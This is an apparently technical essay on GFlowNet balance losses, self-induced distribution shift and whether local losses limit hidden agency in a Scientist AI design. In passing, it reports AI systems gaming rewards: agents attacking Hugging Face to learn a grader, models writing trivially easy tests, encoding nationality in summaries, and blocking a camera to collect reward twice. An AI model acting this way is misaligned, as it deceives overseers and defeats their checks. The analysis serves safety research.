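*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses contrastive trajectory balance, which does not need Z, to address instability in red-teaming. It reports better overall performance than its baselines, and safety training on the varied weaknesses it found gave the target model broader protection. The method also filters noise in the reward and discourages gibberish, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the contrastive loss alone.

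### Chains of hundreds or thousands of tokens

The texts in Wang and colleagues' comparison have at most about 50 tokens, whereas a modern reasoning model can write thousands before it answers. Their experiments also include no loss that checks only single tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about which loss works best on long chains, where credit assignment and noise should both be hardest to manage.

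TB's noise may grow more slowly with chain length than one might expect, at least early in training. While the sampler is still a copy of the fixed model, the token probabilities cancel, and the TB residual depends only on Z and the probability of the answer. In the example with two chains, the residuals are log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, whether the chains have ten tokens or 1,000. As training moves the sampler away from the fixed model, this advantage shrinks because each token adds its own log-ratio to the residual. If these ratios vary independently and by similar amounts, going from ten tokens to 1,000 makes the standard deviation of their sum ten times as large, and averaging it down to the same level takes 100 times as many samples.

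Credit assignment remains difficult even when the residual is not noisy, because TB still weights every token in a chain equally. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that TB's gradient has high variance and reduce it by sampling more responses per question, for example 20 where similar methods use 4. They suggest learned partial energies as a future improvement.

Long chains are also a problem for local checks, because small residuals with the same sign add up along the chain, and the average loss per token does not show this accumulation. The stop-anywhere loss also requires a lot of computation on long chains, because the fixed model must evaluate the answer after each of the 1,000 tokens. A natural choice for an Explainer would be to check only at the end of each statement, using the hubs that Whitammer and colleagues proposed. A chain of 20 statements would then need 20 evaluations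 after the initial one and have 210 stretches to check. Learning the state flows separately might also prevent the failure to stop, since the stop probabilities would no longer have to represent the flows. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not include this version of SubTB.

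## How a sampler affects the data it is trained on

A GFlowNet usually generates its own training trajectories, so every change to the forward policy also changes which trajectories the next batch will contain. The average loss over a batch can fall because training has corrected errors, but it can also fall without the samples becoming more accurate, if the sampler stops visiting states where its errors are large.

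*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. A GFlowNet is a very direct case because it trains on its own outputs.

### The two parts of the gradient

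Let L(τ) be the loss on a trajectory τ and Q the training distribution. If Q depends on the network's parameters, the product rule splits the gradient of the expected loss into two averages over trajectories from Q:

gradient of expected loss = average of ∇L(τ) + average of L(τ) × ∇log Q(τ)

The first part of the gradient, the semi-gradient, treats the sampled trajectories as fixed and changes the parameters to shrink the residuals on them. The second part, the score term, changes how often each trajectory is sampled. Gradient descent on the score term makes trajectories with above-average loss rarer and the others more common, whether or not this brings the sampler closer to the target.

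Standard training keeps only the semi-gradient. The program draws a batch, then differentiates the loss as if the batch came from a fixed dataset. Madan and colleagues describe this procedure for TB, DB and flow matching, so training omits the score term for both local and whole-trajectory losses. For on-policy TB, the remaining term is the gradient of the KL divergence derived earlier.

### A loss that falls as the samples get worse

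Two objects are enough to show what the score term would do. Suppose s0 leads directly to A and B, which have equal rewards, and the sampler produces A with probability p. The correct value of p is 0.5. Let u = log(p/(1 − p)), the network's score for A minus its score for B, and suppose that Z always has the value that minimizes the current expected loss. The residual is then (1 − p)u for A and −pu for B, which gives

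expected on-policy loss = p(1 − p)u²

The gradient with respect to u has a semi-gradient of 2p(1 − p)u and a score term of −(2p − 1)p(1 − p)u². For p above 0.5, a positive gradient moves p back towards 0.5 and a negative one moves it further away:

| p | Expected loss | Semi-gradient | Score term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.396 | −0.348 | 0.048 |
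| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.091 | −0.205 | −0.114 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.014 | −0.048 | −0.034 |

The loss peaks at about 0.44 when p is about 0.917. Beyond that point, the full gradient keeps raising p until the sampler produces almost nothing but A and the loss approaches zero. At p = 0.999, the loss on B is 47.6, but B appears only once in a thousand trajectories, so it barely affects the average. The semi-gradient is positive for every p between 0.5 and 1, so it moves the sampler back towards an even split.

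With the full gradient, a local loss leads to the same collapse. Every trajectory here has one step, so DB and TB are the same loss, with F(s0) in place of Z.

The danger is greater when rewards are unequal. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* gives an example in which the full gradient is zero even though one object has probability 0.25 and its target is about 0.95. If Z stays fitted and the probability starts below 0.25, the full gradient makes the object rarer. The sampler then almost stops generating the object that makes up most of the target distribution, while its expected loss falls.

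Dropping the score term keeps this shortcut out of the gradient, but another part of the training process can bring it back. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts two numbers, where a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient training did not teach the model to use the shortcut. Population-based training, which runs several learners and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, could produce models that relied on it heavily. Anyone who trains several GFlowNets and keeps the one with the lowest on-policy loss makes a similar selection. In the two-object example, this rule selects the sampler at p = 0.999 over the one at p = 0.9.

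### Feedback without the score term

Even with the semi-gradient alone, the sampler determines which errors training can correct. The semi-gradient is 29 times weaker at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.9, although the sampler is much further from the target. The figures in the table are also exact averages, which a real program has to estimate from samples. At p = 0.999, a batch of 128 trajectories has an 88% chance of containing no B, and if Z has already adjusted to A, the loss on such a batch is almost zero.

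The loss can look converged while the sampler misses a whole mode, as in the earlier fork example, where the coverage ratio was large. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that larger batches help little, because all the extra trajectories come from the same policy. If the policy reaches an object with probability ε, finding it takes about 1/ε trajectories on average.

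The probabilities of unlikely steps multiply, so the number of attempts a sampler needs to reach a state grows quickly with the length of the path. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a chain of states that has a high reward at the far end. The sampler initially stops or moves on with equal probability at each state, so it reaches the end of a chain of N steps with probability 0.5^N, which is about one in a million for N = 20. Until it gets there, the reward at the end does not enter any balance loss.

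### Reversing the score term

In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita try to make the score term useful. They start by treating the GFlowNet and its sampler as two players with separate parameters. If both minimize the expected loss, the GFlowNet corrects errors while the sampler moves away from them. If the two players also share parameters, this game becomes training with the full gradient. If the sampler maximizes the loss instead, it moves towards trajectories with large errors, which the GFlowNet can then correct.

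Giving the players in this second game the same parameters reverses the sign of the score term, but that alone does not work. The squared loss is equally large whether a trajectory is too rare or too common, so the reversed term also reinforces trajectories that the sampler already produces too often. In one of the paper's examples, which has two objects, one object has probability 0.25 when it should have about 0.006. The semi-gradient lowers this probability and the reversed score term raises it by the same amount, so the sampler does not change. If Z stays fitted, a sampler that starts with an even split between the two objects converges to this incorrect probability of 0.25.

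Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD), therefore applies the reversed score term only where the residual is negative, meaning that the trajectory is too rare. Let L⁻(τ) equal L(τ) on those trajectories and zero on all others. The parameters then move in the direction

−average of ∇L(τ) + average of L⁻(τ) × ∇log Q(τ)

In the example with equal rewards, the extra term speeds up the return to an even split by a factor of 1 + p²u/2 when p is above 0.5. This factor is 1.9 at p = 0.9 and 4.4 at p = 0.999. NRD needs no second network and adds no settings to tune.

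Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove several results about this update:

- If each trajectory has its own adjustable score and P_B is fixed, NRD and TB have the same single equilibrium that gives every trajectory a positive probability, and it is the correct sampler.
- Under those conditions, on-policy NRD converges to the correct sampler from any starting point at which every trajectory has a positive probability.
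- Take the ratio of each trajectory's probability to its correct probability, and measure the gap between the largest and smallest logarithms of these ratios. From the same starting state, NRD closes this gap at least as fast as TB whenever TB is closing it.
- In a family of distributions with one adjustable parameter, on-policy NRD reaches any given accuracy sooner than TB if Z adjusts immediately.

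The proofs assume exact averages over all trajectories and infinitely small updates. With finite batches, NRD can reinforce a rare trajectory only after drawing it. The convergence results also exclude neural networks, in which changing one trajectory's probability changes many others. Close to the correct sampler, NRD and TB behave almost identically, because the extra term shrinks with the square of the residual. This result also holds for neural networks, so any advantage must come from earlier in training.

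The experiments used four random seeds. On Rings, a grid task whose target consists of two separate rings, the estimated total variation after training was 0.110 for NRD and 0.639 for TB. The TB sampler took 10% of its steps at random, so simple exploration was not enough. NRD also had the lowest average error on the three other grid tasks, although on one of them its lead over a method with a second network was within the variation between seeds.

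In another task, the samplers generated peptides of up to ten amino acids. Dall'Antonia and colleagues drew 1,000 peptides at the start and after every 100 updates, and counted the distinct ones that a classifier rated at least 95% likely to kill microbes. The geometric mean over the four seeds was 11,637 for NRD and 111 for TB. ACE, which uses a second GFlowNet, had the next-highest mean after NRD, at 2,674, and found more than NRD in one of the four seeds. But the researchers counted updates to both of ACE's networks, so ACE ran for half as many iterations and trained on half as many peptides.

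The advantage was less consistent on tasks scored by the best 200 objects found. Every method ran for the same number of iterations on these tasks. ACE had the highest average on four sequence tasks, a teacher method on a fifth, NRD on a knapsack problem, and TB on two tasks with bags of items. Dall'Antonia and colleagues expect the same construction to work with other balance losses, but they tested it only with TB.

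### Changing the training distribution

The other remedies leave the loss alone and change where the trajectories come from. In their 2022 paper on variational inference, Whitammer and colleagues called for more research on how to choose this distribution. The choice matters a great deal even with two objects. The next table shows how many updates it takes to bring p from 0.999 back to 0.9, assuming exact averages, a fitted Z and a learning rate of 0.1 for u:

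| Training method | Share of B at the start | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy TB | 0.1% | about 870 |
| On-policy NRD | 0.1% | about 230 |
| TB with 10% random choices | 5.1% | about 90 |
| TB with a fixed, even split | 50% | about 23 |

Random choices work well here because a single one is enough to reach B. A longer path can require several in the same trajectory. Suppose a mode can be reached only through ten steps that the policy almost never takes, and each state offers two options. If 10% of choices are random, each of those steps has a probability of about 5%, and all ten together have a probability of about one in ten trillion. *Avoid What You Know* gives a similar explanation for why random steps were not enough on Rings.

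A replay buffer keeps rare discoveries in the training data after the policy has stopped producing them. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (Vemgal, Lau and Precup, 2023) found that replay significantly improved mode discovery on grids and in a molecule task, compared with purely on-policy training. But replay can only repeat what some earlier policy found. Local search, one of the methods that *MetaGFN* (2024) reviews, also depends on earlier finds. It undoes the last part of a trajectory and rebuilds it to try to get a higher reward, so it mostly explores objects near known ones.

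### Teachers and explorers

*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to find the errors of the main sampler, the Student. The Teacher's reward for an object is the Student's squared residual on a trajectory to that object, multiplied by 20 if the Student produces the trajectory too rarely. An optional factor favours objects with a high original reward. The Student trains on a mixture of its own trajectories, the Teacher's and, in some experiments, replayed ones.

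The Teacher can generalize to regions that neither sampler has visited, which a replay buffer can't do. However, its target changes whenever the Student improves, so Kim and colleagues use local search on the Teacher's samples to help it adapt.

They tested the method on grids where walls of low reward surround the best cells and a region of moderate reward lies in between. They repeated the experiment with DB, which makes it possible to compare the effect of the loss with that of the training distribution. The table gives the average number of high-reward cells found over five runs:

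| Training trajectories | TB, 256 × 256 | DB, 256 × 256 | TB, 32⁴ | DB, 32⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 734 | 1,025 | 17 | 7 |
| With random steps | 673 | 815 | 24 | 25 |
| With replay of large errors | 2,055 | 899 | 47 | 17 |
| With a Teacher | 2,453 | 1,818 | 247 | 345 |

On the four-dimensional grid, adding a Teacher multiplied the number of cells found by 15 for TB and by about 50 for DB. Switching between TB and DB changed each count by less than a factor of three. The source of the trajectories therefore mattered much more for discovering modes on these grids than whether the loss was local. Part of the difference in the replay row may come from the buffers, which stored finished objects for TB and single steps for DB.

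Kim and colleagues also report L1 distances, which appear to be averages per cell. When these are converted to total variation, the error on the 256 × 256 grid fell with a Teacher from 0.57 to 0.31 for TB, but only from 0.55 to 0.52 for DB. On the four-dimensional grid, it was about 0.86 for both losses, with or without a Teacher. Even the 345 high-reward cells that DB found there are only about a quarter of the 1,296 in total.

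*Avoid What You Know* proposes ACE, which gives its second GFlowNet, the explorer, a more direct target. The explorer samples objects in proportion to their reward (or a power of it), but only those that the main sampler produces too rarely. An object qualifies if the reward implied by the main sampler's probabilities is below a chosen fraction of the true reward, for example a fifth. In the two-object example at p = 0.999, only B qualifies, so a correctly trained explorer never produces A.

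The main GFlowNet then trains on both samplers' trajectories, weighted in proportion to each sampler's estimate of Z. In the example, the two estimates are almost equal, so B receives about half the weight instead of a thousandth. Once no object qualifies, the explorer's estimate of Z falls towards zero and its trajectories lose their influence. The program treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shifting weight to whichever sampler's trajectories had smaller errors, which is the same shortcut that the score term provides.

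### Several samplers and fixed distributions

Younis and colleagues train many GFlowNets in parallel. A classifier splits each object's reward among the samplers, and each sampler trains on its share. To draw from the full distribution, the program picks a sampler with probability proportional to its Z and runs it. If every sampler is correct for its own rewards, the mixture is correct for the original ones. In one version, samplers also pass trajectories to the sampler the classifier assigns them to.

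With 64 samplers and a fixed total number of trajectories, this version found 39% of the 1,024 best solutions to a design problem that resembles plant or animal breeding and is based on a genetic map. Independent samplers found 31%, and 64 copies that shared their gradients found 20%. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated modes, however, adding samplers did not help any method, because any mode at all was hard to reach. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) describes a related scheme that adjusts how the search space is divided during training, and also reports broader coverage with more samplers.

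All these methods still depend on what their samplers visit, so a region that every sampler misses adds nothing to any of their losses. A Teacher learns about the Student's errors from sampled trajectories, and the classifier of Younis and colleagues learns its division from objects the samplers generate.

Only a training distribution that does not depend on the current policy removes the feedback completely. The score term is then zero, and the expected loss can fall only if the residuals shrink. In the two-object example with an even split, the expected loss is u²/4, which rises from 1.2 at p = 0.9 to 11.9 at p = 0.999, so a worse sampler has a higher loss. Madan and colleagues note that any balance loss can use such a distribution if it covers every trajectory, but choosing one is difficult. Uniform sampling is wasteful in a large graph, and a dataset of known good objects omits undiscovered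 modes.

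## Does a local loss stop a sampler from steering its own later steps?

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to avoid hidden agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified. A local loss may seem to help, by the following argument:

1. A one-step loss scores a choice only by the state it leads to.
2. Training therefore gives the choice no credit for its later effects.
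3. A sampler trained this way is therefore less likely to learn to plan ahead, and so less likely to acquire hidden agency.

The safety conditions in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues concern what the training signal depends on. The paper does not use this argument or compare local and whole-trajectory losses. But if the argument were right, anyone building the Explainer would have a safety reason to prefer DB to TB.

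### What a one-step check contains

A detailed balance (DB) check covers only one step, but one of its terms is F(s'), the flow at the next state. F(s') summarizes every reward still reachable from that state, so the check scores a choice by its later effects.

Correct sampling is impossible without this foresight. Suppose the sampler ignores everything beyond the next state and picks a or b with probability 1/2 each, but makes every later choice correctly:

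| Object | No foresight in the first choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| y | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| z | 5/12 | 5/8 |

With the same fixed P_B, DB and TB have the same correct forward policy, so both require the sampler's early choices to account for later rewards to the same extent. They differ in how soon in training those rewards affect the early choices. If z had a reward of 500, both losses would eventually make the sampler choose b with probability 501/503, or 99.6%, although DB's first update does not depend on that reward.

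Although DB trains the sampler one step at a time, the first choice even adapts to the sampler's later mistakes. Suppose a limit of the network forces an even split at b, although the sampler should choose z five times out of six. On-policy TB then teaches the sampler to choose b 69% of the time instead of 75%, because the even split makes b less valuable. On-policy DB gives the same 69%. The check on b → y balances when F(b) is 2, and the check on b → z balances when F(b) is 10. Training settles on their geometric mean, 4.47, so the probability of b becomes 4.47/(2 + 4.47) = 0.69.

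### Four routes from later results to earlier choices

Later results can influence an earlier choice during training in four ways:

- **A shared residual.** TB puts the final reward in the same residual as every choice on the trajectory.
- **A learned flow.** DB stores information about later rewards in F(s') and uses it to train the choice that leads to s'.
- **Differentiation through the states.** Some training programs run a system for several steps and calculate how a small change in an early output would alter the final error. This is called unrolled training. The standard GFlowNet losses do not do this, because the program treats the sampled states as given.
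- **The sampling distribution.** An early choice determines which later states appear in the training data. Standard training omits the score term, so the gradient does not reward a choice for leading to states with small errors, but selection among several samplers can.

Detailed balance (DB) removes only the residual shared by all steps of a trajectory, and the reward still appears in the loss for the last step. Learned flows link the steps instead. Sub-trajectory balance uses both learned flows and a residual shared by the steps of each sub-trajectory.

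Holding F(s') fixed during an update prevents an earlier choice from changing later estimates. This is useful because it stops a choice from adjusting its own evaluation. But later estimates still influence earlier choices. As training proceeds, F(b) rises to 6 and the probability at the first choice moves to 3/4.

The sampler would lose this foresight only if the flows contained no information about later rewards. For example, a program could fix F(a) and F(b) at 1. The sampler would then choose evenly between a and b at the first step, as in the table, and produce z too rarely.

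DB does help oversight in one way, by giving an explicit estimate for every state. An auditor can compare this estimate with the rewards that the sampler actually finds beyond that state. TB gives no such estimate for intermediate states.

### Where a correct sampler still has a choice

Samplers with zero loss can differ in how they build objects. If training also learns P_B, correct samplers can choose a with any probability from 1/8 to 3/8, depending on how they divide y's reward. All of these samplers match the rewards, so which one training finds depends on the starting parameters, the trajectories drawn and which policies the network represents easily.

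This freedom could matter if an observer sees the construction as well as the result. Suppose a sampler proposes sets of five statements and can write each set in 120 orders. With a uniform P_B and zero loss, all 120 orders are equally likely, so the order carries no information beyond the set itself. With a learned P_B, the sampler may favour any of the orders. It could then encode up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of other information in the order, which the loss would neither encourage nor discourage.

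Replacing TB with DB doesn't remove this freedom, because both losses can be zero for any division of y's reward among its routes. Fixing P_B removes it, but gives up the faster training that a learned P_B gave on grids. Using a tree-shaped graph also removes it, because each object then has only one route. If this freedom is a safety concern, the builder should therefore look at P_B and the shape of the graph rather than the number of steps the loss covers.

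### States that carry information forward

When a sampler writes text from left to right, its states form a tree, so the rewards determine every correct forward probability. But each state is the whole text so far, so every later choice can depend on any earlier word. An early phrase can act as a signal to later steps even if a human reader sees nothing unusual in it.

Whether a correct sampler uses such signals depends on the reward. In the earlier example with two chains of reasoning, a correct sampler preferred the chain that more often led the fixed model to the right answer. The calculation is the same if the two chains mean the same thing and differ only in wording, so the sampler learns to prefer the wording that more often leads the fixed model to the right answer, whichever balance loss trained it.

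An imperfectly trained sampler can steer its later steps more, because small detailed balance (DB) residuals with the same sign add up along a chain. Residuals would share a sign if, for example, the sampler consistently favored certain chains. A check for hidden steering should therefore sum the residuals along each complete chain, even if the sampler was trained with a local loss.

Some samplers also have a memory that does not appear in the object. To improve accuracy, *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) adds a hidden vector that a learned rule updates at every step. The sampler uses this vector and the current state to make its next choice. In one example, a sampler moves along a line and may stop at any point. A simple linear policy without memory missed the regions where it should have stopped most often, while the version with memory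 matched the target almost perfectly.

In an ordinary GFlowNet, two trajectories that reach the same state have the same future probabilities. With a hidden vector, the sampler can treat them differently, so early steps can pass on information that is absent from the partly built object. One loss trains both the policy and the memory rule. If the program differentiates through the vector, as is usual for recurrent networks, errors at later steps also train what earlier steps store. Standard GFlowNet losses lack this route. A loss that checks one step at a time would not by itself remove it, because the vector at a late step still depends on all earlier updates.

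### Steering an object and steering the world

Choosing b to keep z reachable is a kind of steering, but it affects only the object being built. The reward of z stays 5 whatever the sampler does. Hidden agency would be more worrying if the sampler learned to change how its outputs are scored or to cause events outside the computer.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe a case of this kind that did not involve GFlowNets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. Their main purpose was to learn how the test's grader worked, so that answers obtained through a shortcut would look legitimate.

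A local loss does not prevent a sampler from learning to influence people if their reactions determine the reward. Suppose x, y and z are explanations, and a company sets their rewards from users' ratings after release. Explanation z flatters its readers, which raises its reward from 5 to 13. DB then learns F(b) = 14, and the probability of choosing b rises from 3/4 to 7/8 because b can lead to z, even though each check covers only one step. TB would produce the same sampler.

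If the reward instead comes from a fixed formula and fixed data, neither loss contains information about what readers do. The source of the reward therefore matters much more here than whether the loss covers part of a trajectory or all of it.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on this distinction. They call training consequence-invariant if its objective and updates do not depend on what happens after the model's outputs are deployed. Lu and Bengio explain that the Predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but training does not reward it for causing that change.

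The 2026 paper states the condition in two forms. The informal one, Requirement 3.36, forbids any signal in the objective, the update rule or the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that favours a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The Predictor may still be trained on questions about consequences, as long as its answers are scored only for accuracy.

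Requirement 5.4 is a symmetry condition. If the prior treats a future coin toss as fair, heads and tails can be swapped in both the possible futures and the Predictor's answers. A consequence-invariant objective gives the swapped Predictor the same score as the original, and the training process must be just as likely to make the swapped update as the original one. The requirement covers every relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged.

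Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the system publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward move, that becomes the true probability. Any prediction in this range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone cannot rule out a Predictor that uses its predictions to steer the number.

A Predictor could drive the number towards 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The symmetry rules this out. Swapping up and down turns 3 into −3, so the announcements at 3 and −3 must add up to 1, but this Predictor announces 3/4 at both. The symmetry does not rule out a Predictor that drives the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

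The requirement applies to the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will usually make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strong, is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and may need relaxing. They argue that rewarding a Predictor for causing preferred outcomes would break the symmetry, but leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

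They also describe one way to meet the informal requirement. The program first trains beliefs that explain the fixed data, then holds those beliefs constant while it trains predictions about the future. Losses on future predictions therefore cannot change the explanations. This resembles DB with a frozen F(s'), except that in DB estimates at later states shape earlier choices, whereas in the Scientist AI construction beliefs about the past shape predictions about the future. "Later" also has a different meaning in each case. The last statement in an explanation may concern an event from centuries ago, while the future in requirement 3.36 begins when the system releases an answer.

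### Does on-policy GFlowNet training qualify?

Bengio and colleagues rule out on-policy feedback, by which they mean feedback from deployed outputs. A GFlowNet in training draws trajectories inside the computer, scores them and discards them. If the rewards come from a fixed prior and dataset, no event outside the computer affects the update, so on-policy training meets the informal requirement whether the loss is DB, SubTB or TB.

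The mathematical symmetry is harder to establish. An update that changes a neural network's output for one sentence may not make the mirror-image change for another, even if the objective treats the two sentences equally. On-policy sampling could also amplify a small initial preference, because the sampler trains more on sentences it already produces often. Using a training distribution that doesn't depend on the policy would remove this amplification, but the updates could still be asymmetric.

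The requirements also concern the Predictor, and a GFlowNet would more naturally serve as the Explainer. If the Predictor's probabilities also set the Explainer's reward, the Explainer helps determine the training data for the model that scores it.

A sampler can drift from the correct distribution when its reward depends on its own output. Suppose objects A and B should have equal rewards, but the sampler produces A 60% of the time, or 1.5 times as often as B. A program then sets the ratio of their rewards to the square of this number and trains the sampler until it matches the new rewards exactly. Over three rounds, the ratio grows from 1.5 to 2.25, then 5.06, then 25.6, and A makes up 96% of the samples. The balance loss is zero at the end of every round. Squaring the ratio is an artificially strong form of feedback, but any loss that compares the sampler only with its current reward would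 not detect this kind of drift.

The drift can occur without an incentive to change the reward, because each round only fits the sampler to the reward it is given. Such an incentive appears if a program differentiates through several rounds, or keeps the samplers that end up with the highest rewards. The 2026 design guards against simple drift by giving the Predictor a fixed posterior as its target, so a Predictor that drifts with the Explainer's proposals should have a higher training loss. This safeguard works only if training checks enough statements that the Explainer is unlikely to propose.

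### Goals that training did not reward

Even a suitable training signal might produce an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues' response to this objection doesn't rely on a local loss. They point out that a Predictor with exactly zero loss equals the Bayesian posterior, which has no goals regarding its own answers, so the danger is limited to Predictors with a positive loss.

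A guardrail would check the Predictor's answers for harm before release. To cause serious harm despite this check, the Predictor would have to underestimate risk repeatedly, in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare among all the Predictors with a similar loss, whatever produces them. Their theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level before training. C limits how much training can increase that share. Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small, because no part of the training signal points towards the dangerous Predictors.

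They imagine a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each. If each of the 10,000 errors had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making them all would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. An inner optimizer would make the errors dependent, because a single mechanism could cause all of them. The argument depends on how rare such mechanisms are and whether ordinary training makes them more likely, and nobody has measured either.

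Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow ranges of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

They offer two further defences. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder. The Explainer must write its reasons as statements, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each one, so reasons that do not support the conclusion should increase the loss. They concede that the network may contain beliefs it cannot express in words, and their guarantee does not cover the safety of larger agents built around the Predictor. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also suggested the precaution of asking for predictions about an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence.

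None of these defences depends on whether a GFlowNet loss covers one step or a whole trajectory. The memory defence fits the Predictor better than the Explainer, because the Explainer can use its early statements as memory while it writes the later ones.

### What happened when other systems had short horizons

Experiments in reinforcement learning show both how a short training horizon can reduce steering and how the effect can fail. Krueger and colleagues tested learners that were supposed to care only about their immediate reward. Each learner played a repeated game against its own previous move:

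| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 but raises the next one by 1. A learner that ignores future rewards should therefore always defect. A simple policy-gradient learner did so almost every time. But Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in 80% to 90% of moves in three of five runs, even though its formula gave future rewards zero weight.

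Krueger and colleagues trace this failure to the training data. In periods when the learner mostly cooperates, its cooperative moves tend to follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, while in periods when it mostly defects, its defections tend to follow other defections and earn −1/2. The estimates mix these periods, so cooperation can look as good as defection. The learner then acts as if it were investing in the future, although its objective doesn't reward this.

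Adding population-based training, which copies the more successful learners, also made cooperation common. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive to cooperate was hidden from the original learner and that the outer selection revealed it. The same could happen to Scientist AI across product generations. Even if every training run satisfied requirement 3.36, a company that kept whichever design its customers liked best would be selecting designs for their consequences.

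Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner received the benefit of each investment. In most settings of the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, but in one setting cooperation still reached 20%. The remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender. In that simulation, selection caused extra changes in the users only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak systems could miss the problem.

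*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of the idea that shorter training horizons make a system safer. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence all of these. This result about incentives does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. They note that language models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, which is further evidence that a short training horizon need not lead to short-sighted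 behaviour.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which raised its measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in the summary's wording. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

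The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a forecast based on outcomes. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting reward as the approval. Although the training horizon was still one step, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to that tone.

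DB is more like this failed version than like MONA, because F(s') is also learned from final rewards. The reward for chains of reasoning has a similar weakness, since it measures how a frozen model responds to the text. A GFlowNet version of MONA would take the flows from an overseer who never sees the later rewards, but this would make the sampler less accurate. If the overseer estimated F(a) at 3 and F(b) at 5, the sampler would choose b with probability 5/8 and produce z 52% of the time instead of 62.5%. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar drawback, and do not recommend MONA for current systems.

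### An experiment that would test the idea

The experiments on MONA suggest a direct way to test the hypothesis on GFlowNets. In a grid task, an agent received a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected this. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera first. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps training took into account, and found that longer horizons made this cheating more likely. But when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

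A GFlowNet version could extend the three-object graph by having the sampler write a marker, 0 or 1, before it builds x, y or z. The marker should not affect the object's value, but a flaw in the scoring program would quadruple the reward of z when the marker is 1. The total reward would then be 8 after marker 0 and 23 after marker 1. A sampler with no foresight would write marker 1 half the time, while one that matched the flawed reward would write it 23/31, or 74%, of the time.

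A second set of problems would use the same numbers, but the fourfold increase would be genuine. This control is needed because DB may exploit the flaw later in training only because it learns about all distant rewards later. The samplers should be compared on how often they exploit the flaw once they have learned the genuine early choice equally well. With a fixed reward, the loss is identical for the two problems, so no balance loss would train a sampler to learn one and ignore the other. It would therefore be more informative to use a reward model and regularly retrain it on the sampler's own outputs.

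The experiment should compare TB, DB, DB with frozen flows, SubTB at several values of λ, and DB with flows from an independent overseer. All should use the same network and the same fixed P_B. Each should run once with a fixed training distribution, once on-policy, and once with selection among several samplers. After training, the researchers could switch only the marker and measure how the later choices respond.

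If a local loss limits steering, exploitation of the flaw should increase with λ, as cheating increased with the horizon in the grid task. If learned flows carry the same information as a whole-trajectory residual, exploitation should barely change with λ, and only the overseer's flows should reduce it.
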